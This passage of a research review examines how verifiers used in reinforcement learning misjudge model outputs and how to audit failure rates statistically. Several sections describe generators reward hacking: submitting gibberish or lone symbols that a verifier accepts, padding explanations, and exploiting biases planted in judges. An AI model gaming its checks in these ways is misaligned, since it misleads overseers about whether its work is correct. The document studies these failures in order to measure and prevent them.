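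After about 450 steps of training against the fine-tuned verifier, the generator began to submit single symbols, such as an opening brace, or long strings of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. This did not happen with the original small model, which had not been fine-tuned. The generator's best average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 55.0% with the rules alone, 57.3% with the original model added, and 55.6% with the fine-tuned one added.

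The accuracy test did not reveal this weakness because it used ordinary attempts at maths problems. When Huang and colleagues tried deliberate tricks, the fine-tuned verifier accepted misleading opening phrases 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7% before fine-tuning. Larger verifiers usually accepted fewer tricks, but the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model accepted 12.0% on average, ten times the rate of the general-purpose model of the same size.

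xVerify, a verifier that gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, resisted almost all the tricks. During training, its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chances to affect the verdict. However, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found less severe reward hacking with small judges that reasoned than with those that didn't, though the generators got worse in both cases. Reasoning may help a verifier judge open-ended answers but make it easier to fool when it only has to compare an answer with a key.

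A weakness also does no harm in training until the generator learns to exploit it. The original small model in the maths study accepted a lone symbol or empty answer 23.6% of the time, yet the generator didn't exploit this. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by adding a known bias to a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praised themselves. In six of eight runs, the generator learned to exploit the bias, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the other two it never did, perhaps because it rarely produced the rewarded feature in that subject. A verifier that isn't exploited in one training run may therefore be exploited in a longer run or by a more capable generator.

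### Verifiers measured against an exact score

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a reference judge by using a task whose true score can be computed. Access rules allow or block an AI agent's request based on ten features, such as the user's role and whether the data is sensitive. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features were enough to settle each decision. The generator has to explain the decision, and its true score depends on whether it cites the features that mattered and leaves out the others.

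The researchers then built worse verifiers and measured each one before training. *Selection error* is the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. If *y* has a higher true score than *y*′, it is

$$P\big(V(y) < V(y')\big) + \tfrac12\,P\big(V(y) = V(y')\big),$$

so 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The *signed gap* is the average of V − S. A verifier with a positive gap is optimistic, meaning that it overrates explanations on average, and one with a negative gap is pessimistic.

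They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each verifier. Its true score started at 0.731.

| What the verifier rewards | Selection error | Signed gap | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact true score | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Stating the right decision | 0.504 | +0.163 | 0.71 |
| Citing features that guarantee the decision | 0.208 | +0.185 | 0.65 |
| Citing all the features in a sufficient reason | 0.132 | +0.052 | 0.69 |
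| True score, with 5% of feature citations misread | 0.043 | −0.027 | 0.82 |
| True score, with 30% misread | 0.308 | −0.117 | 0.64 |

(The signed gaps come from a second audit, on tasks from the training distribution. The first and third scores are averages of two runs.)

The generator did not exploit the verifier with the worst selection error. That verifier gave almost every explanation full marks because almost every one stated the right decision, so in 137 of 150 steps all the rewards were equal and the generator had nothing to learn from. The generator did exploit the two verifiers that rewarded citing enough features but didn't penalize citing too many, by padding its explanations. In one late example, it cited eight features when only three mattered and received a perfect reward for an explanation with a true score of 0.55.

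When the verifier misread 5% of citations, training worked nearly as well as with the exact score. When it misread 30%, the true score fell as far as it did under the exploited verifiers, but the verifier's score was even lower, so it didn't make the explanations look better than they were. These errors don't average to zero, so the Variance Inequality doesn't cover them. A language-model judge with a selection error of 0.090 and a slightly negative gap did no measurable harm, and the true score ended at 0.865.

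Optimistic verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones, once selection error and the number of useful training steps are taken into account. Optimistic verifiers still did more damage when the researchers repeated the work with different software, but the size of the difference was uncertain. The verifier that rewarded guaranteeing the decision lowered the true score by 0.22 relative to exact training in the first set of runs, but by only 0.02 to 0.10 in ten later runs. All the models were small and the task was narrow, so these numbers are unlikely to predict damage elsewhere well. The finding that optimistic verifiers do more damage is more useful, and it fits the rubric study, in which both verifiers wrongly credited more criteria than they wrongly rejected.

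A stronger verifier is worth using if it ranks outputs better and overrates fewer of them, including the padded, empty and garbled outputs that training may produce. Such a verifier can remove much of the gap caused by misjudged outputs. It won't supply a missing criterion, stop easy points from outweighing a serious mistake, or correct a faulty external test.

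## Are the failures present before training or learned during it?

If a model often passes its verifier with wrong outputs after training, it may have made the same mistakes before training, which either left them as common or made them more common. Alternatively, the model may have learned new mistakes because the verifier rewarded them. A developer who wants to find the problem early can sample the model before training it against the verifier, but this can reveal only the mistakes the model already makes.

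It's hard to tell whether a rare failure was present before training. The LeetCode model attempted hacks at a rate of 0.09% before training, so an auditor would have to read about 3,300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a hack attempt. *Fuzzing* the verifier, or feeding it many generated inputs to see which wrong ones it accepts, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the model usually writes. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes doing this before training. Fuzzing can find a weakness that the untrained model never exploits, but it can't show whether the model will learn to exploit it during training.

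### Training on weak and strict tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared training on weak unit tests with training on stricter ones. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python problems from MBPP. In one condition, the model earned a reward for passing the original tests, about three per task. In the other, it had to pass the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Both conditions used the same tasks, random seeds and compute. Zhang ran each condition five times, for 400 steps each, and preregistered the main comparisons before seeing the results.

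The 8.37-point inflation of the training reward that Gupta and Joshi cite comes from this experiment. On 292 tasks not used in training, scored with the extra tests, the models trained on the strict tests did only 0.20 points better than those trained on the weak tests. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. But training raised scores on these tasks by only about 2 points on average, so within that bound the weak tests could still have reduced the gain by about a third.

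Zhang had also audited the weak tests before training. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share predicted which tasks would later reward programs that failed the extra tests, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 tasks the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

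Some of the failing programs were correct, because the extra tests also contain mistakes. Zhang checked all 2,821 failing programs against written rules and confirmed that 1,342 (47.6%) were wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36% to 61%, because the failures cluster on a few tasks. Most of the others failed for reasons such as invalid test inputs or time limits. The share of wrong programs was 68.8% under an earlier version of the rules and fell as Zhang found more faults in the tests.

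The failing set's share of rewarded programs barely changed during training. It was 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang then looked for 11 recurring mistakes in programs written by untrained models. Nine were at least as common in the untrained models' failing set as in the trained models'. This comparison was exploratory, but it fits the view that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the models already made and did not lead them to learn new ones.

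Training had many chances to make the wrong programs more common. The model wrote programs in groups of eight per task, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was in the failing set, so training reinforced only wrong programs. A likely reason they didn't become more common is that the gaps in the tests differ from task to task, so a bug that three tests miss in one problem usually doesn't help with the next. Zhang also found no sign of deliberate tricks, and all 55 wrong programs from the largest recurring group were different.

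The audit again predicted where failures would occur in two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, and new runs of 800 steps again showed no growth. The evidence is weaker for the Llama model, because its test had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four points. All three models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were short, so the results may not carry over to large agents working on long projects.

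### When acceptance rises but correctness falls

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show how errors present before training can come to dominate a generator's outputs. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward. Their mathematical model divides outputs into correct outputs, incorrect outputs that the verifier accepts, and outputs that it rejects. The verifier stays fixed and accepts every correct output. Training always changes the generator's parameters in the direction that raises acceptance fastest.

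Let *A* be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts, and let *q* be the top-score failure rate. The share of correct outputs is then *C* = *A*(1 − *q*). The starting condition consists of the values of *A* and *q* before training. As training proceeds, correctness changes at the rate

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = (1-q)\frac{dA}{dt} - A\frac{dq}{dt}.$$

The first term is the gain from higher acceptance. The second is the loss from errors making up a larger share of accepted outputs. If the loss is larger than the gain, correctness falls even though the reward rises.

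Whether *q* grows depends on how the three groups respond to training. Let *s*_G, *s*_H and *s*_N be the directions in which a change of parameters most increases the log-probability of correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs. Then *q* grows exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive if the change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct outputs. The second is never negative, and it increases with *q* because errors then supply more of the training reward.

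In one of the paper's simulations, the first term starts at −1 and the second at 4*q*, so the failure rate grows immediately only if it starts above 25%. Moya and colleagues began with two-thirds of outputs accepted and tried three starting failure rates. At 10%, acceptance and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

However, the starting failure rate is not enough to predict the result. When the researchers kept it at 30%, correctness fell early, fell late or kept rising, depending only on which features the rejected outputs had.

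### Why verifier data can't distinguish the two outcomes

Moya and colleagues also consider a single prompt with three possible responses, each with its own adjustable parameter. Suppose the verifier accepts X and Y but rejects the third. The generator starts by giving X 20% of the time, Y 30% and the rejected response 50%. Solving the paper's equations for this case gives the following course of training:

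| Accepted | Response X | Response Y |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 79% | 28% | 51% |
| 91% | 27% | 64% |
| 98.4% | 20% | 79% |
| 99.8% | 10% | 90% |

The verifier gives responses X and Y the same reward. If Y is correct, correctness rises from 30% to 90% during training. If X is correct, correctness rises to 28% and then falls to 10%. The responses, rewards and parameter updates are the same in both cases, so collecting more of this data wouldn't show which response is correct.

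The paper proves a general version of this result. A monitor that uses only the training record can't reliably detect whether any accepted outputs are wrong. Even given that some are wrong, it can't guarantee to identify them. No correction based only on that record, including the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct outputs.

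These limits apply when nothing else is known about the task. Someone who reads the code and knows that a solution shouldn't replace its own tests has information that the verifier's scores don't contain.

The researchers also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task that required replacing every digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which the last two digits were right but earlier ones were wrong. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepted and 40% answers that it rejected. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When training also used correctness labels for a random quarter of the accepted answers,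 95.2% of the test answers were correct.

In both this experiment and Zhang's, the errors existed before training, and an audit of the starting model could have found them. The two experiments differ in whether training made the errors more common, which such an audit doesn't measure.

The growth condition suggests why. Copying a hint is a different strategy from applying the rules, and it works on every prompt, so training can favour it separately. A wrong MBPP program often resembles a right one, so an update may raise the probability of both by nearly the same factor, which would keep *s*_H − *s*_G small. Neither paper tested this explanation.

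### Errors that training never corrects

Errors that the verifier accepts can also come to dominate a model's mistakes even when the model isn't rewarded for making them. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies systems in which a cheap model answers each question and a verifier checks the answer. When the verifier rejects an answer, a stronger model replaces it, and the cheap model is trained on the replacement. Wrong answers that the verifier accepts are never corrected.

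Suppose the cheap model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the verifier accepts 30% of those wrong answers and every right one. Suppose also that the stronger model is always right, and that each round of training halves the errors that the verifier detects but leaves the others alone:

| Rounds of training | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
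| 0 | 280 | 120 | 30% |
| 1 | 140 | 120 | 46% |
| 2 | 70 | 120 | 63% |
| 3 | 35 | 120 | 77% |

Users get 120 wrong answers every time, and the model has made no new kinds of mistakes. The falling number of rejections still looks like progress, and the rising false acceptance rate looks like learned exploitation.

In general, the error rate that users see settles at the initial error rate times the initial false acceptance rate, here 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. It can settle lower if corrections also help with errors the verifier misses. In a simulation by Rajput and colleagues, the formula gave 33%, but the error rate ended at 25%. It ended at 30% when the system also trained on the accepted answers as if they were all correct.

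The researchers first measured false acceptance in real language models without any training. GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers to school maths problems from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model in the same family. On harder problems, stronger verifiers cut the rate for a 7-billion-parameter model from 42% to between 5% and 9%. But one of them, GPT-4.1, rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which wiped out much of the saving from using a cheap model.

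The training loop failed because fine-tuning on the corrections made the cheap model worse with every stronger model the researchers tried. In one run, the error rate estimated by the verifier stayed near 3%, while the true rate for the answers users would receive ranged from 14% to 32%. This supports the warning about judging a system by its own verifier, but it comes from a single run. The predicted floor on errors applies to a loop that improves the model, so the evidence for it still comes only from the theory and the simulation.

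### Why exploitation grows under some verifiers

In the rubric study, the exploitation rate rose under a weak judge, whereas Zhang found no increase under weak unit tests. Gupta and Joshi attribute many such differences to whether the model can learn to trigger the verifier's errors. A judge that gives credit for vague or partial answers can do so on any question, so the model keeps earning rewards for the same habit. By contrast, most gaps in the MBPP tests reward a particular mistake on a particular task.

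The increase in failures under the weak judge may still come from mistakes the model already made before training. The mix of mistakes barely changed, so Mahmoud and colleagues concluded that training "simply produces more of the same", though their broad categories could miss new kinds of mistakes.

The arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues give more direct evidence that a trigger's effect depends on the starting model. Gupta and Joshi report that the damage tracked the product of how often the model produced the trigger before training and how much extra reward the trigger brought. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without this verifier error. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

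Length of training probably explains less. Zhang saw no growth even in the 800-step runs, while most of the models that Wang and colleagues trained against biased judges began exploiting those judges in fewer than 800 steps. This comparison is rough because the amount of data per step can vary greatly between experiments.

The number of available exploits may matter more. A long medical answer can always include another loosely relevant claim, while a short Python function has fewer ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. The rubric study also used a larger model.

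The two studies also measured different things, which may explain part of the contrast. Zhang counted all rewarded programs, while Mahmoud and colleagues counted only newly credited criteria.

Even a known exploit is hard to forecast from the starting model. *SimHack* (2026) shows that a model with a higher initial hacking rate can take longer to reach the point where hacking dominates. Changing the task order, the number of attempts or the learning rate can also lead to markedly different results from the same starting model. An audit therefore needs to be paired with external tests during training.

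### An experiment that could decide

The design in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) comes close to separating the two explanations. The researchers plant 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as gibberish or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, in the starting model's training examples. They plant each kind at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%, rotating the rates over three runs so that each kind appears at all three. A control model receives none. Before reinforcement learning, they measure how often the starting model gives each answer and how often each judge accepts it on 471 problems.

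This separates how common an exploit is at the start from how well it works. But planted phrases may behave differently from natural mistakes. All 14 kinds also compete within the same model, and together they make up about a quarter of the examples.

A decisive experiment would do the same with mistakes that a model makes naturally. Researchers would prepare versions of one model in which a particular accepted error is common, rare or as close to absent as possible. They would train each version on the same tasks, once against weak unit tests and once against a weak judge, and run an external test throughout. If training only amplifies existing errors, the error should stay rare in the versions that started without it. If it becomes common in those versions, training can teach it. Using both verifiers on the same tasks would also show how much of the difference between the MBPP and rubric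 results comes from the type of verifier.

The researchers would need to sample the starting models heavily before calling an error absent. An audit of 16 programs per task, like Zhang's, has an 85% chance of missing an error that occurs in 1% of programs. Zhang's training runs later produced programs in the failing set on 74 tasks the audit had marked as clean.

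## How to design the test and estimate the size of the failing set

External tests are often too slow or expensive to run on every output, so evaluators usually have to estimate the failing set from a sample. The internal verifier V takes little time or money to run, so an evaluator can score every output with it and run most of the external tests on the outputs that score highly.

### Drawing the sample

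A sound audit has four steps:

1. Fix the version of the verifier, the cut-off on V, the pass mark on S and the number of external tests. Also decide how to count outputs that get no verdict, such as programs that time out.
2. Generate many outputs under the conditions of normal use, and score all of them with V.
3. Draw a random sample of the outputs above the cut-off, and a smaller random sample of the rest.
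4. Run the external test on both samples. If people do the judging, hide V from them.

The sample from above the cut-off estimates the top-score failure rate, which is the share of outputs above the cut-off that fail the benchmark. Multiplying that rate by the share of all outputs that score above the cut-off gives the failing mass, which is the share of all outputs that score above the cut-off and fail the benchmark. The cut-off can be a quantile or a fixed score, as long as it matches how the system uses the verifier V.

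The smaller sample shows whether the verifier helps. Suppose 10% of accepted outputs fail the benchmark. If 70% of rejected outputs fail, the verifier is very useful, but if only 10% of them fail, it is useless. An evaluator who tests only accepted outputs can't tell these cases apart. They also can't see how many correct outputs the verifier rejects, so they don't know whether a lower cut-off would be better.

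Simply pooling the two samples can give the wrong overall failure rate. Say a tenth of all outputs are highly rated, and the evaluator tests 1,000 of those and 200 of the rest. If 10% of the highly rated outputs and 70% of the rest fail, 240 of the 1,200 tested outputs fail, or 20%. But the failure rate for all outputs is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 70% = 64%.

Choosing a cut-off or verifier on the same data used to measure its failure rate makes that rate look too low, for the same reason that best-of-n favours overrated outputs. Suppose a developer tries ten prompts for a judge model, audits a separate 100 highly rated outputs for each, and keeps the prompt with the fewest failures. If the true failure rate is 10% for all ten, the chosen prompt's measured rate will be about 5.7% on average. The effect is usually smaller when comparing cut-offs on a single sample, because the outputs they accept overlap.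 The developer should choose the prompt or cut-off on one sample and measure its failure rate on a fresh one.

Reusing the external test for tuning turns it into another internal verifier. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, guarded against this when they built a system that writes verifiers for agent tasks. They divided the tasks into one set for developing changes, one for deciding which changes to keep, and one held back. They kept only four of the 32 rounds of edits.

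*Veritas* was also tested on two benchmarks added after its main design was fixed. Its agreement with the official verdicts (Cohen's kappa) was 0.79 and 0.72 on the two benchmarks used in development but only 0.47 and 0.55 on the new ones. The new benchmarks were probably just harder, rather than the drop being due to overfitting, because the best rival system on each benchmark also fell, from 0.73 and 0.69 to 0.39 and 0.47, and *Veritas* kept its lead.

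The sample size also needs to be set in advance. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a single sample size chosen beforehand. If a team compares two equally good systems at ten points during data collection and stops at the first significant difference, it has about a 19% chance of wrongly concluding that one is better, instead of 5%.

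### How many external tests to run

Suppose an evaluator tests 300 highly rated outputs and none of them fail. If the true failure rate is *R*, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *R*)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives *R* = 0.99%, so the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 1%. In general, the limit after *n* tests without a failure is about 3/*n*. An evaluator needs about 60 tests without a failure for a limit of 5% and about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%.

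To estimate a failure rate *R* to within a margin *h* at 95% confidence, the number of tests is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,R(1-R)}{h^2}.$$

For a rate of 3% and a margin of one percentage point, this gives about 1,120 tests. Halving the margin takes four times as many. If the evaluator instead sampled from all outputs and α were 0.1, only one in ten tested outputs would be highly rated, so the same precision would take about 11,200 tests.

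The formula assumes a roughly normal distribution, which fits small counts poorly. If 3 of 100 outputs fail, the usual normal interval runs from −0.3% to 6.3%. The Wilson interval, which avoids impossible values, runs from 1.0% to 8.5%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations with small samples and recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail data. It strongly advises against bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, for samples below 100. If all 300 outputs in an audit pass, every resample also contains 300 passes, so the bootstrap interval has zero width.

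### Several outputs from the same task

Outputs from one task tend to pass or fail together, so ten outputs from one task carry less information than one output from each of ten tasks. If the evaluator tests *m* outputs per task and the correlation between outputs from the same task is *ρ*, the required number of tests grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With ten outputs per task and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the audit that needed 1,120 independent outputs now needs about 4,140, from 414 tasks. More outputs per task can't fully replace more tasks, because at this correlation even unlimited outputs from one task give only as much information as 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 independent ones. The audit therefore needs at least 336 tasks.

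An evaluator could test one highly rated output per task, but would then have to weight each result by the number of highly rated outputs for that task. Without the weights, a task with one such output would count as much as a task with ten.

The loss of information can be large. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) plans an experiment with 864 runs in each condition, spread over 144 tasks. With a within-task correlation of about 0.2, these runs provide as much information as 400 to 550 independent runs. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, cites a finding by Evan Miller that standard errors can more than triple when researchers account for repeated sampling of the same item. An evaluator would need nine times as much data to offset a threefold increase.

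### Known-right cases and attacks

A random sample shows how often failures occur in ordinary use, but it will probably miss a rare exploit that training could later make common. Evaluators can look for such exploits by building test cases for which they already know the correct verdict.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, had 19 models write a verifier for each of 222 agent tasks, such as cancelling a booking or fixing a bug. They then ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden cases of four kinds:

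| Kind of case | Right verdict | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | Accept | 222 |
| Other valid solutions | Accept | 1,344 |
| Ordinary mistakes | Reject | 2,629 |
| Attacks on the verifier | Reject | 798 |

The verifiers accepted 21% to 70% of the right solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of the wrong ones, depending on which model wrote the verifier. In one task, where the agent had to process a credit-card request, the verifier rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted actions left out an optional lookup of the customer's past disputes.

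The test needs known-right cases as well as attack cases, because a verifier that rejects everything also rejects every attack. On tasks where the verifier checks the final state of a system, verifiers written by GPT-5.6 Sol accepted none of the attacks but only 23% of the right solutions. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every case for their task.

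Constructed cases can have the wrong label too, so Yin and colleagues audited their cases and the benchmarks' original verifiers together. They ran each verifier on every case, compared the verdict with the intended label, and settled disagreements by reading the task. They repeated the runs to check that the verdicts stayed the same. They also altered one part of the verifier at a time and looked for a case whose verdict changed. If no verdict changes, the cases don't test that part. The audit removed 45 of the original 267 tasks, 35 of them because a program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

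Zhang and colleagues used similar checks and easy ways to make wrong cases. For a bug fix, they used an empty patch and the official patch with one of its added lines removed. For a customer-service task, they took an agent's run and removed the last action that changed the database. Small deletions like these don't always make a solution wrong, so the researchers manually judged every case where the official verifier disagreed with the intended label.

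The wrong cases included in a test can change which verifier looks best. Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, tested models that check statements about videos. Some of the false statements denied that an event happened, while others described the event but got a detail wrong, as a generator's mistakes mostly did. Choosing a verifier by its accuracy on the denials lowered accuracy on the wrong details by 8.9 percentage points.

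Success on constructed cases can't replace a random audit. Attacks make up 23% of the wrong cases in *VerifierBench* because the researchers built that many, and a real generator might produce far fewer or far more.

### Correcting for mistakes in the external test

If the external test itself makes mistakes, the observed failure rate needs a correction. Let *c* be the share of wrong outputs that the test catches, and let *e* be the share of right outputs that it fails. If the true failure rate is *R*, the observed rate *r* is

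$$r = cR + e(1-R), \qquad\text{so}\qquad R = \frac{r-e}{c-e}.$$

The Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978 for medical screening, corrects a measured failure rate for the test's own errors. Suppose 12% of highly rated outputs fail a test that catches 80% of wrong outputs and fails 5% of right ones. The corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 9.3%. Out of 1,000 outputs, about 93 are wrong. The test catches 75 of these and misses 18, and it also fails 45 right ones.

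If only 5% of outputs had failed this test, the corrected rate would be zero, and every observed failure could be a false rejection. Below 5%, the formula gives a negative number, which means chance or a wrong value for *c* or *e* has affected the result.

The evaluator has to estimate *c* and *e*, and this adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include it in the confidence interval. If the evaluator tests *n* outputs, estimates *c* from *m*₁ known-wrong outputs and estimates *e* from *m*₂ known-right ones, the variance of the corrected rate is about

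$$\frac{1}{(c-e)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + \frac{R^2\,c(1-c)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-R)^2\,e(1-e)}{m_2}\right].$$

With 1,120 tested outputs, 100 known wrong outputs and 100 known right ones, Lee and colleagues' 95% interval for the example runs from 1.9% to 14.5%. A perfect test on the same 1,120 outputs would give 9.3% plus or minus 1.7 points. Nearly four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about *e*, because most highly rated outputs are right and even a small error in *e* affects all of them. Under their rule for dividing the known cases, about 40 would be wrong and 160 right, which would make the interval about 15% narrower.

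The denominator *c* − *e* also matters, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. This difference, called Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. The main score in *VerifierBench* is *J* averaged over tasks, and the best model in the main comparison, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.62.

### Why the error rates must come from highly rated outputs

When the verifier rates a wrong output highly, it has missed the error. If the external test misses some of the same kinds of error, it will pass a larger share of these outputs than of wrong outputs in general.

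Suppose the test catches 90% of all wrong outputs but only 50% of the wrong outputs that the verifier rates highly. With 12% observed failures and *e* = 5%, the corrected rate is 15.6% using the 50% figure, which is the right one here, but only 8.2% using the 90% figure.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the share of correct outputs differs between the known cases and the audited ones. But *c* and *e* must be the same in both, and selecting by V can change them.

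A judge's error rates may not carry over from one generator to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions, using Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (*J* was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's). Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates made Gemma appear 33 points worse, with an interval from 19 to 49 points. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points worse to 53 points better.

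Measuring *c* on highly rated outputs takes a lot of work. If 9.3% of them are wrong, an evaluator has to review about 1,070 to find 100 wrong ones. After carefully reviewing that many random outputs, the evaluator already has a good estimate of the failure rate and doesn't need the correction.

Even with unlimited test results, the corrected estimate in the example would have about 22% more variance than an estimate from the careful reviews alone. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two answers is better. None of the seven judge models they examined was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to improve on human labels alone, though one of them, GPT-4.1-mini, was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

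### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same information by combining many easily obtained scores with a few careful labels. The labels supply the basic estimate, and the scores correct it if the labeled sample happens to be unrepresentative.

Suppose a system produces 5,000 highly rated programs and the hidden tests fail 12% of them. Engineers review a random 200 of the programs and find that 9% are wrong. The hidden tests had failed 10% of those 200, compared with 12% overall, so the reviewed programs were probably a little better than average. The estimate should therefore go up:

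$$\hat R = 9\% + \lambda\,(12\% - 10\%).$$

The original method uses *λ* = 1. A later version, PPI++, uses the *λ* that minimizes the estimate's variance. If the hidden tests have the error rates used above, that *λ* is about 0.6 and the estimate is 10.2%. If the hidden-test scores were useless, *λ* would be near zero and the estimate would depend on the engineers' reviews alone.

The gain depends on the correlation *κ* between the cheap scores and the careful labels. With *n* labels and *N* cheap scores, the labels are worth about

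$$\frac{n}{1-\kappa^2(1-n/N)}$$

labels without the cheap scores. In the example, *κ*² is about 0.45, so the 200 reviews do the work of about 350, and the margin of error falls from about 4 points to 3. Arawjo suggests as a rule of thumb that *κ*² should be at least 0.4 for a judge model to be worth including, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. Arawjo's software also requires at least 15 human labels.

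V is usually a poor source of easily obtained scores. If V and S are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, their correlation among the tenth of outputs with the highest V is only 0.23, because V varies so little there. That makes *κ*² about 0.05. With a pass-or-fail verifier, every accepted output has the same V, so V can't help predict S among them. The evaluator needs a different source, such as a second judge or the hidden tests.

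More automatic scores can't make up for a weak judge. *The RAT* (2026) uses a Bayesian model to evaluate systems that look up documents before answering. It added 5,000 automatic judgements to 200 human labels, which narrowed one interval only from 0.094 to 0.080, about as much as 75 more human labels would have. The gain was small because the judge accepted too many wrong answers for its verdicts to be very informative.

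Prediction-powered inference also requires the careful labels to come from a random sample of the outputs being studied. Reviewing only programs that look suspicious would bias the estimate. An evaluator can review uncertain cases more often, but must record each output's probability of selection and use a version of the method that accounts for it.

It worked better than the Rogan–Gladen correction in Fiedler's comparison, but on the biology questions it estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8. The interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points did not include the true value. Fiedler advises evaluators to make weaker claims when *J* is low, whichever correction they use.

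### Comparing two systems

Testing whether a new verifier or training method has lowered the failure rate takes more data than many people expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the top-score failure rate from 10% to 5%, a developer needs to test about 435 independent outputs before the change and 435 after it.

Many benchmarks are much too small to detect a change of that size. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, calculated the smallest difference in pass rate that a benchmark could reliably detect, starting from a rate of 65%:

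| Tasks | Detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 50 | 23 points |
| 80 | 19 points |
| 100 | 17 points |
| 500 | 8.2 points |

These figures assume an 80% chance of detection and independent samples for the two systems. Running both systems on the same tasks usually helps, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. McNemar's test, the standard test for such paired data, uses only the tasks that one system passes and the other fails.

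The number of tasks still limits which differences a test can detect. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) shows that two systems must differ on at least six tasks, all in favor of the same system, before the exact test gives a p-value below 5%. With 48 tasks, that is a difference of at least 12.5 percentage points. In simulations with realistic disagreement between the systems, the true difference had to be 20.7 points for an 80% chance of detection. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that a 60-task comparison would detect a true improvement on 5% of tasks only 7.9% of the time, and that detecting it reliably would take 157 tasks.

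Sampling several answers per task can help detect smaller differences between systems, because it reduces the random variation in each system's result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example by Miller in which this lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%.

An evaluator comparing two verifiers on the same outputs can skip many external tests. Suppose each verifier accepts 1,000 outputs, and 800 of these are the same. Those 800 add the same number of failures to both counts, so the evaluator only needs to test the 200 outputs that each verifier accepts and the other rejects, which takes 400 external tests instead of 1,200. If 60 of the outputs accepted only by the first verifier fail, and 30 of those accepted only by the second do, the failure rates differ by 30/1,000, or 3 percentage points.

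Finding no significant difference between two systems doesn't show that they are equally good. Liu and colleagues compared neighbouring entries among the top 30 on SWE-bench Verified and found no significant difference in any of the 29 pairs, so the benchmark can't rank neighbours.

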